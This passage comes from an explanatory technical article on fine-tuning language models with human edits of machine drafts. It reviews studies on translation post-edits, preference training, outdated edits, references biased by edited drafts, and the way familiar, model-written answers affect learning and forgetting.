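When a different model from the one being trained wrote the draft, the kept tokens don't cancel out, and training pulls the model towards the other one's habits. Suppose a drafting model uses a certain phrase in 90% of the places where it would fit, people writing unaided use it in 50%, and it remains in 75% after editing. If the drafting model learns the edited text's frequencies exactly, its use of the phrase will fall from 90% to 75%. A different model that started at 50% would rise to 75% on the same data.

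Repeated rounds could further reduce the model's use of the phrase. If the improved model writes the next drafts and editors again remove the same share of the gap, its use will fall to about 66% and then to about 60%. These figures are calculated from invented numbers, and nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with edited answers.

The two cases also overlap. If a developer starts each round of fine-tuning from the pre-trained model and uses drafts by the previous round's finished model, those drafts come from a different model than the one being trained, although a closely related one.

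### Retraining translation systems on corrections

Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, tested how well a statistical system learned from professional translators' corrections. They hired 16 translators for each of two language pairs, French–English and English–German. The translators did part of the work by ordinary post-editing and the rest in an interactive mode, typing the translation themselves while the system suggested how to continue.

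Post-editing was faster than the interactive mode. For French–English, the estimated time per sentence was 46.0 seconds with post-editing and 54.6 seconds in the interactive mode. For English–German, it was 51.8 and 63.3 seconds, respectively. Translators also stayed closer to the draft when post-editing.

The researchers then adjusted the system's settings using some of the corrections and tested it on others. They scored it by the share of its output that would have to change to match a translator's version, so a lower score is better. The table gives the English–German results.

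| Corrections from | Before | After | After, with extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-editing | 41.05 | 40.34 | not available |
| Interactive mode | 44.05 | 43.99 | 42.35 |

Green and colleagues conclude that interactive corrections are easier to learn from than post-edits, since they improved the system by 1.70 points (the paper prints 1.80), compared with 0.71 for post-edits. But nearly all of the larger gain came from extra features that they extracted from the interactive mode's logs. Without those features, the interactive corrections improved the system by 0.06 points, so this comparison gives no reason to think that closeness to the draft made the post-edits harder to learn from.

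Learning to match the corrections did not always bring the system closer to independent translations. After retraining on the interactive corrections with the extra features, its BLEU score against independent translations rose from 39.33 to 40.30 for French–English but fell from 23.12 to 21.73 for English–German, partly because the German output had become too short. In one medical text, the independent translation had "previous chemotherapy treatment", while most of the translators making corrections wrote some version of "line of chemotherapy", a standard medical term close to the French. The retrained system produced "one line of chemotherapy before", the same wording two of those translators had used.

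The experiment used only a few hundred corrected sentences per condition and changed how the system weighted its existing options. A neural model can learn much more from its training text, including habits the developer didn't intend to teach.

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* reports results from fine-tuning the language model Tower-Base on human edits of drafts by other neural systems. The edited drafts were 7,000 German translations of Wikipedia sentences and 9,290 Russian translations of text from Microsoft Office. The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality measure used here without a reference translation. Higher scores are better.

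| | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on preferences | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Fine-tuning brought the model to about the level of the edits and no higher, as expected from imitation. It also made the original drafts more probable, although they were not in the training data, because each edit shares most of its words with its draft.

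The researchers also measured how often the model gave the edit a higher average probability per token than the draft, leaving out unedited pairs. After fine-tuning, this share rose from 57.8% to 61.7% on German test sentences and fell from 59.5% to 57.2% on Russian ones. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The model had learned to translate about as well as the editors, but fine-tuning did not clearly make it score their corrections above the drafts more often.

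The Russian result is partly a special case. Before training, the model often translated its instructions instead of the source text, so learning the task would have made almost any reasonable Russian translation more probable. Editors had also left 56.7% of the Russian training drafts unchanged, compared with 6.4% of the German ones.

### Using the draft as a rejected answer

Preference training uses the draft as well as the edit. In direct preference optimization, the method Meta used for Llama 3, the loss depends on a margin:

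margin = log [p(edit) / p₀(edit)] − log [p(draft) / p₀(draft)]

Here p is the probability from the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. A larger margin gives a lower loss. Every token before the editor's first change follows the same words in both texts, so it contributes equally to both terms and cancels out. Later tokens that the editor kept don't cancel exactly, because the words before them differ, but much of their effect should still cancel.

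An error the editor missed appears in both the draft and the edited version, so preference training does little to make that error more or less likely. Fine-tuning on the edited version would train the model to reproduce it.

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* uses a variant of the standard preference loss that aims for a fixed margin between the edit and the original translation, since the standard loss always rewards a wider margin. The best-scoring model also kept a fine-tuning term in the loss during preference training. It gave the edit the higher probability in 69.3% of German test pairs and 68.4% of Russian ones. With preference training alone, the Russian score was 72.90 at best, because the training taught the model which of two translations was better but hardly taught it to translate.

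The researchers used a smaller version of the same quality measure to decide when to stop training, which could inflate the scores. The combined method also scored better on MetricX, a separate measure, but no human raters judged the translations.

Training can also separate the corrections from the rest by giving individual tokens different weights. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* describes earlier work in which some of the same researchers compared a system's translation with the human edit. They gave negative weight to tokens that appeared only in the system's version, so that training made those tokens less probable. A developer could do the same with edited answers if it had saved the drafts.

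### When the model has outgrown the edits

Edits can go out of date as models improve. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model from OpenAI, on human edits of drafts from older neural translation systems. Collecting new edits for every new model would cost Amazon too much. For English–Hindi, the team selected about 24,000 edits that made the language more conversational or corrected the punctuation.

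The edited translations were closer to the old drafts than to GPT-OSS's own translations. The average edit rate was 0.426 from the old draft and 0.517 from GPT-OSS's translation. Of the edited segments, 55.3% were closer to the old draft and 23.7% to GPT-OSS's. Dhaipule and colleagues take this as confirmation that editors preserve the old system's wording. The result fits that explanation, but nobody translated the segments from scratch, and unaided translators might also have chosen words closer to the old system's.

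Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each model's translations passed seven checks, including style, fluency and accuracy. The table shows changes from the untrained model in percentage points. The last column gives BLEU scores against the human edits; the untrained model scored 37.4.

| Training method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 | 45.8 |
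| Direct preference optimization | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 39.1 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 | 36.4 |

Fine-tuning made the model's translations much more similar to the edited ones, as measured by BLEU, but hardly raised the share that passed every check. Fluency improved, but terminology got worse by 3.3 points. Style barely improved, even though the researchers had selected the edits largely for their style.

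The first term of StalePO, the researchers' own method, lowers the probability of both the edit and the draft, but lowers the draft's more. A second term penalises the model if its original translation becomes less probable, and a third limits how far its predictions can shift at each token. The model can then learn what the editors were trying to change without imitating the text they produced. Each term alone made almost no difference, but the first two together raised the share passing all the checks by 7.4 points.

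Professional translators checked 2,000 Hindi segments and found that StalePO gained 13.8 points, close to the automatic result, but lost 3.5 points in accuracy. They did not evaluate the fine-tuned model, so the evidence against plain fine-tuning comes only from the automatic judge. Each method's figures come from a single training run. For English–Turkish, the researchers used 10,000 unselected edits, and StalePO gained 4.6 points, but no human checked the result.

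A developer with answers edited from a 2024 model's drafts may have the same problem today. The current model may write better answers than the edited ones, though the edits could still show which habits annotators disliked. Meta's remark that Llama 2 often matched its annotators suggests that models can also catch up with text people write from scratch. Dhaipule and colleagues advise against their own method when the edits are better than the model's output, because imitation works better then.

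### Edited text as a test set

Developers usually set aside part of a dataset to test the trained model. If that part consists of model drafts that people edited, the test will favour models that write like the drafting model.

This happened by accident in WMT20, the 2020 translation competition. The organisers had forbidden agencies to use machine translation for the references. *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, 2021) showed that most of the official Czech reference was edited output from ONLINE-B, one of the systems being tested, and the agency later admitted it. The researchers commissioned two more translations from scratch and compared ONLINE-B with the best system in the competition.

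| | ONLINE-B | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 70.5 | 82.8 |
| BLEU, edited reference | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| BLEU, first independent reference | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| BLEU, second independent reference | 26.4 | 30.2 |

Human raters and both independent references put ONLINE-B well behind. The edited reference put it ahead by five points.

Human raters still scored the edited reference at 85.6, above every machine translation, which surprised Kloudová and colleagues. But it kept some of the draft's faults. The English mentioned a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at someone's mansion, and the draft could be misread as placing the dinner at a restaurant of that name. The editor added a preposition that made that misreading explicit.

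A test set can be biased even if none of the systems being compared wrote the drafts. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of systems after replacing human references with other systems' translations in which raters had found no errors. On average, BLEU then agreed with human raters about which system was better in 64.7% of pairs, down from 73.8%. Agreement for COMET, a measure trained on human ratings, fell only from 69.3% to 68.5%. The researchers used these translations as a stand-in for edited ones and did not test real edits.

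Measures like COMET may not be enough when the references come from edited drafts. In Amazon's Hindi experiment, the professionals preferred StalePO's translations to the untrained model's, but StalePO's scored lower on COMET against the edited references (82.9 versus 83.6). The company's style guide asks for some English words, such as "enter", in Hindi spelling, while the edited references used a formal Hindi word.

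The same bias may affect *LangMark* (2025), a larger dataset of 206,983 human edits of marketing translations into seven languages. One company's customised neural system produced the drafts. For German, that system scored 81.1 on chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, and the best of four commercial competitors scored 75.7. The customised system's training on similar texts probably gave it a real advantage, but the reference translations were edits of its own drafts, so the editors' habit of keeping its wording could have widened the gap.

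This implies that a model fine-tuned on edited answers can score well on a test set of similar edits without writing better answers. A developer needs some test answers that people wrote from scratch, or human ratings that don't depend on a reference. The developer could also check for the bias as Kloudová and colleagues did, by comparing how closely the reference matched the output of the suspected system, ONLINE-B, and that of another good system. ONLINE-B was the closer match in 104 of the 130 documents.

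### Answers close to the model's own style

So far, closeness to a machine draft has seemed harmless at best. The strongest evidence that it could help comes from experiments on answers that models wrote without human editing.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, on the same mathematics, common sense and programming questions, with answers written by humans, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. They tested each model on the subject it had trained on and checked whether it got worse at the others, a problem known as forgetting. The table shows how many school maths problems Mistral-7B solved after training on up to 1,000 examples from each of three subjects. Before training, it solved 41.3%.

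| Subject of the training data | Human-written answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Algebra | 26.4% | 55.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 25.8% | 46.2% |

Training on human answers to algebra or common-sense questions made the model much worse at school maths, while training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions made it better. Llama 2's results were less consistent. After common-sense training, it scored 13.2% with human answers and 37.9% with GPT-4's, but after algebra training the two scores were almost equal (36% and 35%).

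Ren and colleagues attribute the advantage to familiarity, because even before training, both models could predict text by other language models more easily than the human answers. They also tested a simpler explanation, that GPT-4's answers gave more detailed reasoning, by having GPT-4 expand the human answers into detailed steps while keeping the human style. After training on the expanded answers, Mistral-7B solved 50.6% of the school maths problems, less than with GPT-4's own answers, even though the expanded answers were longer (about 315 tokens on average, compared with 180). In algebra, it solved 22.3% of the problems with the expanded answers, 20.6% with the original human answers and 30.2% with GPT-4's own.

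The expanded answers are the closest thing in this experiment to edited responses, although here a person wrote the draft and a model edited it. Their results fall between those for human and model answers, which shows that length alone doesn't explain the model answers' advantage. Better reasoning could still explain it, because GPT-4 may solve a problem more clearly when it doesn't have to follow someone else's solution.

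Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, used familiarity to choose between model-written answers. For each of about 80,800 maths, logic and programming tasks, they collected answers from several models and checked that the new ones were correct. They then chose the answers that the model being trained already gave the highest probability. The table shows the trained models' average scores on coding and maths tests.

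| Training answers | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable for the trained model | 36.3 | 41.5 |
| All from the strongest model, Llama 3.1 405B | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 |

Familiar answers were more useful than answers from the strongest model, and more useful than three times as many answers chosen without regard to the model. Models wrote all the answers, so this comparison controls for the author better than one between people and GPT-4. The familiar answers could still differ from the rest in other ways, such as being simpler.

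Edited answers should be more predictable to a language model than answers written from scratch. The Beemo tests described earlier give some support for this, since the edited answers were usually the more predictable ones. But those tests didn't involve training a model on either kind of answer, so the claim that edited answers also reduce forgetting is an inference.

### Easier learning against inherited faults

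The training studies answer different questions, depending on who wrote the text.

| Study | Text used for training | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | Human corrections | Post-editing and interactive translation |
| *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* | Human edits | Fine-tuning and preference training |
| Dhaipule and colleagues | Human edits of older drafts | Several training methods |
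| Ren and colleagues | Human-written and model-written answers | The two kinds of answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model-written answers | Familiar and less familiar answers |

None of these papers compares a model trained on human-edited text with one trained on text that people wrote from scratch for the same inputs. The first three show that models can learn from edits, and the last two suggest that models learn more easily from familiar text. The claim that edited answers train a better model than handwritten ones depends on both findings, and the evidence for the second comes mostly from small models solving problems with checkable answers.

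Results on those problems may overstate the benefit of closeness. Zhang and colleagues checked the new answers before choosing the most familiar ones, so they didn't rely on familiarity to tell right answers from wrong ones. In edited advice or essays, some of the draft's errors will remain, and a common misconception may be more familiar to a model than the truth. Zhang and colleagues also warn against taking answers only from the model being trained, because this could reinforce its biases and leave it with nothing new to learn.

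The risk from an error the editor misses also depends on which model wrote the draft. If the trained model wrote it, the model already makes that error, and the developer mainly loses a chance to correct it. A draft from another model may contain errors that are new to the trained model, and fine-tuning will teach them. This is a reason to prefer the model's own drafts when they are good enough, and to check facts more carefully in drafts from elsewhere.

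Repeated rounds of editing would not remove every error from a model's own drafts. If half of the annotators catch a mistake and the model learns from their corrections, the mistake should become rarer with each round. A mistake that none of them notice will appear in the next round's drafts as often as before.
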